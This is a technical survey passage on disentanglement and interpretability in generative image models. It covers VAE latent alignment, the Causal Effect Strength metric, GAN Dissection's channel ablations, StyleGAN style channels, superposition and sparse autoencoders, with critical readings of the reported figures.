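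The independence penalties mostly made the encoder's sampled latent values less correlated, as intended. But for most methods, the encoder's means, which people usually inspect, unexpectedly became more correlated as the penalty grew.

Higher disentanglement also didn't reliably help a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples. But few of the models were well disentangled, which weakens this as evidence against disentanglement. The datasets were also simple pictures of shapes, cars and toys. Locatello and colleagues fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better at other values. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, adds that the scores don't always reflect the same notion of disentanglement.

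### Why VAEs often line up anyway

VAEs put one factor on one latent variable noticeably more often than chance would suggest. If all rotations were equally good, they would hardly ever do so. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the tendency to a simplification in the standard encoder.

A VAE's encoder outputs a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, meaning that each latent variable has its own standard deviation and is uncorrelated with the others. Developers probably chose this for convenience, but it aligns the noise that the encoder adds in training with the coordinate axes, so rotating the latent space can increase the training loss.

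Rolínek and colleagues explain the effect with a decoder that turns two latent variables into three numbers, $(4x+y,\ -3x+y,\ 5x-y)$. Noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$ on $x$ and $\sigma_y^2$ on $y$ causes an average squared error of

$$50\,\sigma_x^2+3\,\sigma_y^2$$

The KL penalty contains a $-\log\sigma^2$ term for each variable, which grows as the variable is encoded more precisely. The model can limit the penalty by encoding $x$ precisely, since noise in $x$ adds a lot to the error, and leaving $y$ noisy. After a 45-degree rotation, the error becomes $30.5\,\sigma_x^2+22.5\,\sigma_y^2$. Noise in either variable now adds substantially to the error, so the model can't limit the penalty by leaving one of them noisy. With the same total precision, the smallest possible error is more than twice what it was before the rotation.

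One can also work out what the model gains from the better orientation. For squared error and small noise, choosing the best noise levels leaves a cost that depends on the orientation only through

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\log\big(\|c_1\|^2\,\|c_2\|^2\big)$$

where $\|c_j\|^2$ is the squared effect of latent variable $j$ on the output. The product is 150 before the rotation and about 686 after it, so the original orientation saves roughly $0.76\beta$.

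A bigger $\beta$ therefore pushes the latent variables more strongly towards alignment, which helps explain why β-VAE often does better than an ordinary VAE. By the same reasoning, the push should nearly vanish in latent diffusion models whose autoencoders weight the KL penalty at a millionth.

Rolínek and colleagues show that this part of the training objective generally favours latent variables that alter the image in perpendicular directions when each is changed slightly. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data, also finds perpendicular directions.

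To test the explanation, they trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output any covariance matrix, which restores the freedom to rotate the latent variables. On dSprites, a set of small black-and-white shapes, this model's disentanglement score averaged 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder with no noise. The ordinary β-VAE's score varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.15), but the two β-VAEs differed only in the suspected cause, and the modified one scored lower, as predicted.

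The mechanism separates directions by how strongly they affect the pixels, which may not match how a person would divide up the scene. It also can't distinguish directions with equal effects. If moving a shape sideways changes as many pixels as moving it up, a latent variable could just as well control diagonal movement as horizontal movement.

A GAN has no encoder and adds no such noise in training, so this argument gives no reason to expect its latent variables to line up with anything. The next section discusses another place to look, StyleGAN's style channels.

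### Labels and restricted models

Khemakhem and colleagues get around the rotation problem by using an additional observed variable $u$, such as a class label or a photo's timestamp. They assume that the latent variables are independent once $u$ is known, and that their distributions change with $u$.

For example, suppose $z_1$ has variance 1 and $z_2$ has variance 4 in pictures with label A, and the variances are swapped in pictures with label B. After the 45-degree rotation, the covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 1.5 for label A and −1.5 for label B. The rotated variables are therefore not independent within a label, which rules them out.

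Under their conditions, one can recover the original variables except for their order and a separate, possibly non-linear rescaling of each. In some versions of the result, roughly those where the label shifts only the means, the recovered variables are also linearly mixed. In an experiment on artificial data with known factors, their model, iVAE, came close to the true joint distribution of images and latent variables, while an ordinary VAE didn't.

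*I Don't Need u* (2021) lists four conditions for the guarantee to hold for iVAE: the generative model can approximate any function, the encoder's family of distributions contains the correct one, the data are infinite, and training finds the best possible solution. No real training run meets all four. The label must also take enough different values, at least 11 for a model with ten latent variables.

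Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, need no labels. They assume that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it is made of flat pieces joined at creases. A network whose only non-linearity sets negative numbers to zero is one example. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply under these assumptions because many of the functions $f$ in the theorem bend space smoothly, and a decoder made of flat pieces can't undo such a bend exactly.

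Their weakest result determines the latent distribution up to an affine transformation, which is any combination of rotating, stretching and shifting. This result applies to the ordinary VAE with one Gaussian, but because it allows rotations, $u_1$ and $z_1$ are still equally acceptable. Stronger assumptions about the mixture and the decoder leave only the order, scale and origin of the variables undetermined.

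Identifiability is useful in practice because it would make the latent variables repeatable. Kivva and colleagues note that without it, retraining after a small change to the data or settings can produce a very different model. An engineer who had labelled the latent variables of one model would then have to start again after an update. But even a perfectly identified variable is defined only within the assumed model, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will match a concept people have a word for.

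### Attributes that occur together

The usual prior makes the latent variables independent, but attributes in real photographs often aren't. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the labels "male" and "no beard" are strongly related. If one latent variable controlled only the sex of the face and another controlled only the beard, the two attributes would be independent, and the model would generate far too many bearded women. So a model with independent latent variables can't both match these data and give each attribute its own variable.

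Let two attributes $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1, with correlation 0.8. Independent standard normal variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ can reproduce them as $a=z_1$ and $b=0.8z_1+0.6z_2$. Changing $z_2$ affects only $b$, but changing $z_1$ affects both attributes. If the two attributes affect the image equally strongly and in separate ways, the preference that Rolínek and colleagues describe should favour a different solution, in which one variable controls the sum of the attributes and the other their difference, so that each variable changes both attributes.

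This is a problem for editing faces, because adding a beard without changing anything else requires separating attributes that occur together in the data. A stronger independence penalty doesn't help, because it favors independent latent variables, while the attributes in the photographs are correlated. An alternative, covered in a later section, is to look for separable parts among groups of channels inside the generator.

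### Measuring how much each variable matters

Disentanglement scores compare latent variables with known factors, and don't say how strongly a variable affects the output or how the network computes it. Roy and colleagues wanted to measure both. Their 2025 study, which extends earlier work on three kinds of VAE and two datasets, covers six kinds of VAE, five datasets and three random seeds, or 90 training runs. They intervene at four levels:

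- They change one factor of the input image, such as the position of a shape, and record which latent variables respond.
- They set one latent variable to new values between −3 and 3 and record how the decoded image changes.
- In activation patching, they run the network on one image but replace chosen activations with those from another image, then compare the results.
- In causal mediation analysis, they change the input but let only one component of the network receive the change, and compute what fraction of the total effect it passes on.

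The second level gives their main measure, Causal Effect Strength (CES). For latent variable $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{CES}(i)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|D(z)-D(\tilde z_i)\|^2\big]$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $z$ encodes the image $x$, and $\tilde z_i$ is the same code with variable $i$ set to a different value. A high CES means that the variable changes many pixels, or changes some of them a lot. It doesn't say what the variable controls. Moving a large object and slightly tinting the whole picture can give the same number.

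These are the averages for four of the five datasets. The table omits MPI3D, the fifth, because its DCI score often came out infinite.

| CES / DCI | dSprites | 3DShapes | CelebA | SmallNORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 8.23 / 0.10 | 22.85 / 0.67 | 15.86 / 0.10 | 3.40 / 0.27 |
| β-VAE | 5.02 / 0.31 | 18.84 / 0.81 | 14.85 / 0.09 | 2.37 / 0.22 |
| FactorVAE | 7.69 / 0.10 | 21.34 / 0.75 | 14.53 / 0.08 | 3.19 / 0.24 |
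| β-TC-VAE | 8.23 / 0.09 | 22.88 / 0.68 | 15.74 / 0.08 | 3.30 / 0.27 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 7.88 / 0.17 | 19.51 / 0.87 | 15.87 / 0.07 | 3.54 / 0.23 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.17 / 0.08 | 9.42 / 0.42 | 2.27 / 0.05 | 1.82 / 0.06 |

The results for β-TC-VAE are close to those for the standard VAE because the two have the same training objective in this study. β-TC-VAE splits the KL penalty into three separately weighted parts, but this study set all three weights to 1, so the parts add up to the ordinary penalty. The study therefore compares, in effect, five training objectives rather than six.

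Roy and colleagues' main finding is a trade-off between CES and disentanglement. On dSprites, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 16 steadily lowered the average CES from 8.1 to 3.1, while DCI rose from 0.09 to 0.57, though it dipped along the way. A plausible explanation is that a heavy penalty weakens some latent variables, and the ones that still carry information have to specialise.

The evidence across different kinds of VAE is limited, though. The correlation between CES and DCI was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes, but each was calculated from at most five averages. The published averages for 3DShapes give −0.98 only if DIP-VAE-II, which had one failed score, is left out. Including it gives −0.92. On CelebA and SmallNORB, the correlations were positive and not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion nevertheless claims that the trade-off holds for every dataset tested.

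The random seed mattered here as well. The DCI of β-VAE on dSprites ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 over three seeds.

On CelebA, none of the penalties raised the DCI score above the standard VAE's. This is consistent with the problem of correlated attributes, but all the scores were so low that their order is weak evidence.

Roy and colleagues also propose that β-VAE does badly when the data have nearly as many factors as the model has latent variables, because the penalty then suppresses variables that the model needs. SmallNORB doesn't fully fit this explanation, because it has five factors, like dSprites, yet β-VAE did worse than the standard VAE on SmallNORB.

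CES fails on VQ-VAE, a model with discrete latent variables. VQ-VAE replaces each code from the encoder with the nearest of 512 stored codes before decoding. If a sweep changes the code only a little, the nearest stored code stays the same, and so does the picture. The CES on dSprites was therefore only 0.17, although VQ-VAE reconstructed the pictures better than any of the other models. Its CES on 3DShapes was 9.42, which is not near zero, although the paper describes VQ-VAE's CES that way in general. Swapping one stored code for another would be a fairer test, and Roy and colleagues suggest it for future work.

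### How far to sweep

The range from −3 to 3 suits a variable whose values spread over that range. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), the same team argues that a fixed range exaggerates the influence of a variable that the encoder keeps within narrow limits. The new version of CES instead sweeps three effective standard deviations either side of the encoder's mean. The effective standard deviation $\sigma^{\text{eff}}$ is the larger of the spread of the encoder's means over the dataset and the typical noise that the encoder adds to one image.

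If a decoder's output changes by an average of $J$ for each unit of the latent variable, a sweep from −3 to 3 changes the output by an average of $1.5J$, because the average distance from the centre is 1.5. If the effective standard deviation is 0.1, the calibrated sweep runs only from −0.3 to 0.3, and the average change is $0.15J$. The fixed sweep overstates the variable's influence tenfold, and its end points lie 30 standard deviations from the centre (the paper gives 300).

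The factor of ten applies to the 2026 version of CES, which averages absolute differences. The 2025 formula squares the differences, so the error for the same variable would be a factor of 100.

How often this happens is less clear. According to the paper, an effective standard deviation of 0.1 is common under a strong KL penalty. But that penalty pushes the total variance of the latent values towards 1, and this total is roughly the variance of the means plus the variance of the noise. If the two add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so the effective standard deviation is at least 0.71. The fixed sweep would then overstate influence by at most a factor of 1.4, or 2 with squared differences. A value of 0.1 would mean that the model is far from its prior.

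The right range also depends on the question. Someone studying how a VAE represents existing data should stay close to the values the encoder produces. New samples come from the prior, where every latent variable has a standard deviation of 1, so a range from −3 to 3 is about right for studying them, even for a variable that the encoder confines to a narrow band.

### Which findings hold up

The 2026 study covers 75 training runs of five kinds of VAE on dSprites and four tabular datasets, including census and credit records. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so the study isn't an independent replication. Neither paper lists a journal or conference that has reviewed it.

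The 2026 study measured disentanglement with MIG and a new score instead of DCI, so it didn't retest the trade-off between CES and DCI. The new score, Feature-Group Disentanglement, measures whether each latent variable responds to one group of input features. On dSprites, β-VAE again had a lower CES than the standard VAE (0.133 against 0.168). Its MIG was higher (0.099 against 0.052), but its Feature-Group Disentanglement was lower (0.114 against 0.199). Across the dSprites averages for all five kinds of VAE, calibrated CES has a correlation of about −0.8 with MIG and almost none with Feature-Group Disentanglement. Whether the trade-off still appears after calibration seems to depend on the measure of disentanglement.

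A strong KL penalty was harmful again, and much more so on tabular data. On the Adult census records, β-VAE's CES was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the standard VAE, and its reconstruction error was about twice as high. That error was identical to three decimal places for all three seeds, as we would expect if the decoder ignored the latent variables and returned the same average record every time. This supports the general warning about β-VAE but not the explanation based on the number of factors, because the study didn't vary the number of latent variables.

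The collapse also shows how closely CES follows reconstruction quality. Over all 75 models, the correlation between CES and reconstruction error was −0.89. Roy and colleagues argue that the penalty does harm by worsening reconstruction, so CES and reconstruction quality should fall together. That seems reasonable, but comparisons of CES between models then need to include their reconstruction errors. A high CES doesn't indicate a useful model either, since it went with slightly lower accuracy when a classifier used the latent variables (a correlation of −0.28).

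The abstract's main claim is that modularity, the study's measure of how far separate groups of features affect separate latent variables, is about 50% lower on tabular data than on images. But the averages in the paper are 0.092 for tabular data and 0.125 for images, a drop of 26%. Only the standard VAE and FactorVAE show a drop of about half, and β-VAE had higher modularity on tabular data. When Roy and colleagues assigned features to groups at random, the average score over all models fell only from 0.099 to 0.080, so most of the score doesn't depend on the meaning of the groups. The comparison included only one image dataset, which was artificial, so it isn't safe to generalise the result to images.

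CES will probably still fail on discrete latent variables after calibration, because changing the length of the sweep doesn't stop the model from replacing each code with the nearest stored one. However, the 2026 study did not include VQ-VAE. The rankings changed again between dSprites and the tabular data, which supports the 2025 finding that no kind of VAE is best on every dataset.

The layer-by-layer findings seem less reliable. In 2025, Roy and colleagues reported that the first two layers of β-VAE's encoder passed on 12% to 14% of the effect of a change in shape and the third only 0.1%, and concluded that early layers contribute the most. In 2026, every layer scored close to 100%, on dSprites as well. They attribute this to the new encoders being simple chains, where nothing can bypass a layer, so freezing any one of them blocks the whole effect.

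The convolutional encoders of 2025 were also chains, although the researchers believe these encoders were different. Each had three convolutional layers followed by one linear layer, so everything that reached the latent variables had to pass through the third convolutional layer. The very small figure for that layer therefore probably reflects how the study measured mediation, not where the network processes shape.

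Activation patching has the same limitation. Replacing all the activations in any one layer of a chain with those from a second image makes the rest of the network compute exactly what it would have computed for the second image. As expected, the 2026 study found nearly the same effect at every layer. Learning which part of a chain does what requires replacing only some of the channels in a layer.

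## Testing what single channels do

One can find out what a few channels in a layer do by overwriting only those channels and running the rest of the generator. Radford and colleagues did this with windows in 2015. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues extended the method to any object that a segmentation network can recognise. They first look for channels that are active where the object appears, then switch channels on and off to find out which ones produce it.

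The tests used Progressive GANs trained on scenes such as churches, kitchens and living rooms. Most of the tests were on the fourth layer, which has 512 channels.

### Matching channels to objects

The procedure enlarges a channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the activation exceeds a threshold. A segmentation network separately marks the pixels that belong to a class, such as "table". The intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two masks agree:

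$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged grid of channel $u$, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold, and $s_c(x)$ is the mask for class $c$ in the generated image $x$. The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the number in at least one, each averaged over many images. If the channel's mask has 200 pixels, the table's mask has 300, and they share 125, then 375 pixels lie in at least one mask and the IoU is 125/375, or about 0.33.

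Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each pair of channel and class. They choose the threshold that makes the channel's mask most informative about the class, measured on separate images as the mutual information of the two masks divided by their joint entropy. They then label each channel with the class it matches best. The candidate classes are 336 kinds of object, 29 object parts and 25 materials, plus the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects.

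One channel in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. In the same layer, 31 channels matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 channels matched sofas, and a conference-room generator had separate channels for people's heads and bodies.

Most of the object channels were in the middle of the network. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no channel in the first layer matched an object. Many channels in layers 4 to 7 did, while those from layer 10 onwards mainly matched materials, edges and colours. Someone who wants to remove sofas would therefore do best to start in the middle layers.

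A channel counts as a match if its IoU is above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy is above 0.75. These thresholds are fairly low, so a match can be quite loose for small objects. For example, two masks of 300 pixels each pass the IoU test if they share only 29 pixels. If pixel accuracy covers every pixel in a 256 × 256 image, the same two masks score above 99%, because most of the image is in neither mask.

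The counts are probably more useful for comparing models than for describing one. Giving Progressive GAN's discriminator statistics about the whole batch of images increased the number of types of object, part and material with a matching channel by more than 40%. Also normalising the activations at each position increased the number of matching channels by 19%.

### Switching channels on and off

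A channel can match an object without helping to produce it. Suppose a channel is active wherever there is a sofa, but the next layer multiplies it by weights near zero. Its IoU with the sofa could be perfect, yet switching it off would barely change the image. Conversely, a channel that carries the lighting of the whole room might be needed to produce a recognisable sofa but match no object class.

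Bau and colleagues therefore intervene on the channels. They split the activations at some positions $P$ into a chosen set of channels $U$ and everything else, and compute two new images with the later layers $f$:

$$x_a=f(0,\;r_{\text{rest}}),\qquad x_i=f(k,\;r_{\text{rest}})$$

The first image ablates the chosen channels by setting them to zero. The second inserts them by setting them to constants $k$, which are the average activations of those channels at positions where the object is present. The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference in how much of the object the segmentation network finds:

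$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

If trees cover 20% of the tested positions after insertion and 4% after ablation, the ACE is 0.16. Bau and colleagues divide the ACE by the class's usual share of the image so that rare and common classes can be compared. If trees normally cover 10% of the image, the result is 1.6.

Because the formula compares insertion with ablation, a set of channels can score well by adding trees even if switching the channels off removes few trees. For someone who only wants to delete an object, it is more useful to look at the ablated images separately.

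Objects tend to depend on several channels, so the next problem is to find the best set. There are about $4\times10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 of 512 channels, far too many to test. Testing the channels one at a time would be quick but could miss redundant ones. If either of two channels is enough to produce a door, only switching off both removes it.

Bau and colleagues replace the choice of channels with a continuous problem. They give every channel a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 and intervene partially:

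$$x'_a=f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\;r_{\text{elsewhere}}\big),\qquad x'_i=f\big(\alpha\odot k+(1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\;r_{\text{elsewhere}}\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each channel is multiplied by its own weight. A weight of 0 leaves the channel alone, a weight of 1 replaces it completely, and 0.3 moves it 30% of the way. Small changes in the weights now usually cause small changes in the image, so gradient descent can improve all 512 weights together. It minimises

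$$-\delta_{\alpha\to c}+\lambda\|\alpha\|_2$$

where the second term discourages large weights. The search starts from weights proportional to the IoU scores. During the search, half the sampled positions contain the object, and the other half are places where the object would appear if every channel were set to $k$. Otherwise a search for door channels would spend most of its time on sky and grass. At the end, the procedure keeps the 20 channels with the largest weights.

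This doesn't guarantee the best set of 20, because the search optimises partial changes to all the channels, while the final intervention changes a few completely. The search can still find a useful set. In a church generator, ablating larger groups of tree channels removed more trees and left the buildings intact. The same channels worked for every image.

### Removing artefacts and objects

To repair the visual artefacts mentioned earlier, a person chose the channels by eye instead of using the ACE search. They looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated each channel most strongly, and picked 20 channels whose images had obvious faults. Ablating these channels lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 random channels left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, and the image with random channels ablated 49.9% of the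 time.

The comparison with random channels is good evidence that the choice of channels mattered. But Bau and colleagues computed FID on 10,000 images chosen for strongly activating the faulty channels. These images had the most room to improve, so the improvement on ordinary samples would probably be smaller. The talk abstract *On the Units of GANs*, also by Bau and colleagues, reports different figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0%, and doesn't explain the difference. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than its exact size.

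They also tried to find the faulty channels automatically. For each channel, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed the FID of that group. Ten of the 20 channels with the worst scores were among the 20 that a person had picked. Random selection would find about one, so the score is informative, but it missed half of the channels the person had picked.

Some objects were much easier to remove than others. In conference rooms, ablating a set of 20 channels erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator never learned to leave out chairs because they define a conference room.

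Another possible explanation is that chairs depend on more than 20 channels. The dining-room and living-room generators had 31 table channels and 65 sofa channels, and the church experiment removed more trees as the set of channels grew. Extending the chair set until the chairs vanished or the image no longer looked like a room would help distinguish between the two explanations.

An ablation lasts only while someone keeps overwriting the channels. Making it permanent requires changing the weights, which a later section covers.

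### Doors that don't appear in the sky

Inserting channels shows where in an image they can produce an object, which ablation doesn't. Bau and colleagues took 20 door channels in the church generator and set them to their usual door values at a single position. When the position was on a building, a door often appeared, in a size, orientation and style that suited the building. Insertion worked particularly well where there was already a window. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

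They traced the change through the later layers, dividing the change in each channel by that channel's average size. The effect grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore combine the door signal with the surrounding activations and can override it.

"Door channel" is therefore shorthand for a channel that contributes to a door in a suitable context. If an experimenter tests it only in the sky, it appears to do nothing. Bau and colleagues left open how the later layers suppress the signal. The answer matters to anyone who wants to put objects in unusual places, because changing a middle layer may not be enough if the layers after it restore the usual arrangement.

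Zero and $k$ are also somewhat arbitrary values. A generator might never compute zero in all 20 channels together with the existing values in the other 492. If so, the later layers receive an input unlike any they had in training, and some of the change in the image may come from that rather than from what the channels normally do.

### Disagreements about labels

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the image patches that most strongly activated each of the 512 channels in one layer of a living-room generator. Between five and nine people described each channel in a word or two. For 201 channels, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. People agreed less on the other 311 channels, about 61% of the layer.

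The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of the 201 channels, and for 104 of those it chose the same word as the people. Most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". In a second round, raters judged 149 of the 154 automatic labels accurate.

The five failures came partly from the human procedure. People saw the 20 images that activated the channel most, while the computer used 1,000. One channel highlighted mostly sofas in the top 20 but mostly ceilings in the larger sample. People commonly interpret a channel by looking only at its strongest examples, which here gave a description that didn't fit most of the channel's activity.

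In the remaining 47 cases, people agreed on a description but the computer had no confident label. For example, one channel responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which the segmentation network has no class for. The next section covers methods that group channels without labels, so they don't depend on a list of classes.

The segmentation network can also mislabel distorted images, because it was trained on real photographs. In bedrooms generated by an older GAN, WGAN-GP, it labelled some channels "sky", "ground" or "building". Bau and colleagues removed many of these labels by ignoring channels when the images that activated them most strongly had an FID of 55 or more, but the right cut-off depends on the data.

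The same segmentation network also guides the search for causal channels and measures how well they work, so the search could in principle favour channels whose ablation turns a window into something the network doesn't label as one. Bau and colleagues did find that ablation sometimes replaced windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings. A second segmentation network or human raters would make a better final check.

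### StyleGAN's style channels

StyleGAN makes it easier to change one channel at a time. Its intermediate code $w$ sets a scale for each channel in each layer. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) treats each scale as a separate control, called a style channel. StyleGAN2 has 9,088 style channels at a resolution of 1024 × 1024, of which 6,048 scale the grids of activations and 3,040 affect only the conversion to colours.

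One number in $w$ affects the scales of many channels throughout the generator, whereas one style channel changes a single grid. It changes that grid at every position, so where the image changes depends on where the channel is active and on the later layers.

Wu and colleagues compared the controls using the DCI scores from the previous section. Since nobody knows the true factors behind a generated photograph, they used classifiers for attributes such as smiling and grey hair. Disentanglement was 0.31 for the original latent variables, 0.54 for $w$ and 0.75 for the style channels. Completeness, which is high when each attribute depends on a single variable, was 0.21, 0.57 and 0.87 respectively. For each attribute, they used only the 2% of images where it was most clearly present and the 2% where it was most clearly absent, so the scores may be lower for ordinary faces.

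To find style channels with a local effect, *StyleSpace Analysis* computed the gradient of the image with respect to each channel. The gradient shows which pixels change when the channel's scale changes slightly, so it measures the channel's effect on the image, whereas the IoU in *GAN Dissection* only measures how well a unit's activation overlaps with a region. The pixels with the largest gradients were then compared with the regions marked by a segmentation network. A channel counted as locally active if it affected the same kind of region most in the majority of 1,000 images, and no other kind was the most affected more than half as often.

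In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31%) passed, compared with 15% in the car model and 8% in the bedroom model. Most of the passing channels were in the middle layers, as in *GAN Dissection*. Some gave surprisingly fine control, with separate channels for the visibility of an ear, its shape and an earring. But local effects weren't always meaningful. Wu and colleagues examined the ten most localised channels for each region of the face, and judged between four (for ears) and ten (for eyebrows) to be meaningful.

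A user may prefer to start from an attribute. For this, Wu and colleagues take some images that have it, such as faces with grey hair, and express each style channel as a number of standard deviations from its average over all generated images. They then rank the channels by

$$\theta_u=\frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

where $\mu_u$ is the mean of these values over the examples and $\sigma_u$ is their standard deviation. A high score means that the channel differs from normal in a consistent way. If the grey-haired faces average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 4.

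This ranking only finds correlations. Grey hair often occurs with wrinkles, so a channel for wrinkles could also rank highly for grey hair. Wu and colleagues therefore changed each of the top 30 channels and looked at the images. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes, and for 14 of those 16 the top-ranked channel controlled the attribute. No single channel cleanly controlled any of the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Age changes the skin, the hair and the shape of the face, so a single channel is unlikely to control it.

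With only 20 example images and a search limited to channels active in the relevant region, the method ranked at least one verified channel in its top five more than 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested this only for smiles, sideburns and grey hair.

### Ten edits and 94 channels

He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025), in *Generative Fields*, examined which style channels matter most when an edit can use all of them. They trained a network that takes a photograph of a face and computes changes to the 4,928 style channels of a smaller StyleGAN2. Adding these changes gives a generated person the pose and expression in the photograph. For each of ten such edits of one face, they listed the 50 channels that changed most. The ten lists contained only 94 different channels.

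The ten lists of 50 contain 94 different channels, each appearing in more than five lists on average. Ten random lists would contain about 478 different channels, so the overlap is far greater than chance. He and colleagues conclude that edits of pose and expression depend mainly on a few channels.

The experiment supports the weaker claim that the editing network makes its largest changes to the same few channels. The cut-off of 50 is an assumption. A large change to one style channel may affect the image less than a small change to a more sensitive one. Repeating the edits with only the 94 channels would test the conclusion more directly. Some of the overlap could also come from using one network to compute all ten edits for the same face.

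He and colleagues tested whole layers by applying the changes in only some of them. The generator has 13 convolutional layers, numbered from 0. Lower errors and higher identity scores are better. The identity score measures whether the face still looks like the same person.

| Layers with changes | Pose error | Expression error | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.67 | 0.028 | 0.76 |
| 3–6 | 1.21 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
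| 6–11 | 0.84 | 0.033 | 0.69 |
| 0–7 | 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.75 |

The first layers were best for pose and the middle ones were much better for expression, which fits the sizes of the grids in those layers. If the channels are numbered in layer order, the five that He and colleagues single out as most important (448, 518, 645, 747 and 776) are all in the first two layers. Wu and colleagues found hardly any locally active channels that early, which is what we would expect if these five control the whole face.

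The third row shows that an automatic pose score can mislead. Changes in the late layers gave a lower pose error than changes in layers 3 to 6, but the faces were torn. The late layers can't rotate a head, and He and colleagues explain that changing them forced the face to match the target pose anyway, which damaged the image.

### More features than channels

Many channels have no simple description, and many concepts are spread over dozens of channels. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels. Each feature is then a pattern across several channels, or a direction in activation space, and the features share channels.

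Suppose a layer has two channels, which can take negative values, and has to represent windows, lamps and paintings. It could use three directions at angles of 120 degrees:

$$\text{window}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{lamp}=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad \text{painting}=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. If there is only a lamp, the reading is 1 for the lamp and 0 for the other two features, so nothing is lost. If there is a lamp and a painting, the activations are $(-1,0)$, and the readings for the lamp and the painting are both ½ instead of 1. Sharing channels therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

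Ablation gives confusing results in such a layer. Switching off the first channel removes windows, but also reduces the reading for a lamp or a painting to ¾. Switching off the second doesn't affect windows, but makes lamps indistinguishable from paintings, because both become $(-\tfrac12,0)$. The layer represents all three objects, even though neither channel has a function that a person could name.

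The results from *GAN Dissection* are compatible with superposition but don't prove it. A concept can be spread over 65 channels that represent nothing else, and a channel can lack a description because there is no common name for what it does. StyleGAN's style channels may line up with attributes better because the architecture scales each channel separately, which makes it convenient to control an attribute through a single channel.

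### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the main current response to superposition. Bohacek and colleagues used one to list the concepts that diffusion models omit, but researchers also train them on a generator's own activations. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the standard form. For a vector of activations $a$,

$$h=S(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,h+b_{\text{dec}}$$

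Training makes the reconstruction $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible. The code $h$ has many more entries than $a$, and the function $S$ or an extra penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction in activation space, and the corresponding entry of $h$ is the strength of that feature. In the two-channel example, we would hope to recover the three directions for windows, lamps and paintings. We could then remove a lamp by subtracting its direction, without affecting the window.

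*CASL* (2026) describes how to apply this to images. It treats the activations at each grid position as a separate vector and trains the sparse autoencoder on all of them. It then links some of the autoencoder's entries to labelled concepts and changes those entries to check the effect on the image. This last step corresponds to the second half of *GAN Dissection*, but uses learned directions instead of channels.

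A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately doesn't necessarily learn a useful set of features. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on five layers of two diffusion models that generate an image in one step. Some of the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well while using only a small part of their dictionary of features. A rarely active feature gives few examples for working out its meaning, so Xu and colleagues leave out any feature active in fewer than 64 of their sample images.

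Their method finds a feature from a written request such as "red dress". It uses SigLIP 2, a network that can compare images with text, to represent each feature as an average of the image patches that activate it most, then selects the feature closest to the request. Matching "red dress" directly may select a feature for dresses in general. Subtracting the text representation of "dress" first emphasizes "red". This increased the average effect in the target region but didn't consistently protect the rest of the picture. In one example, doubling the strength of the change didn't make the dress any redder by their measure, but nearly doubled the change outside it.

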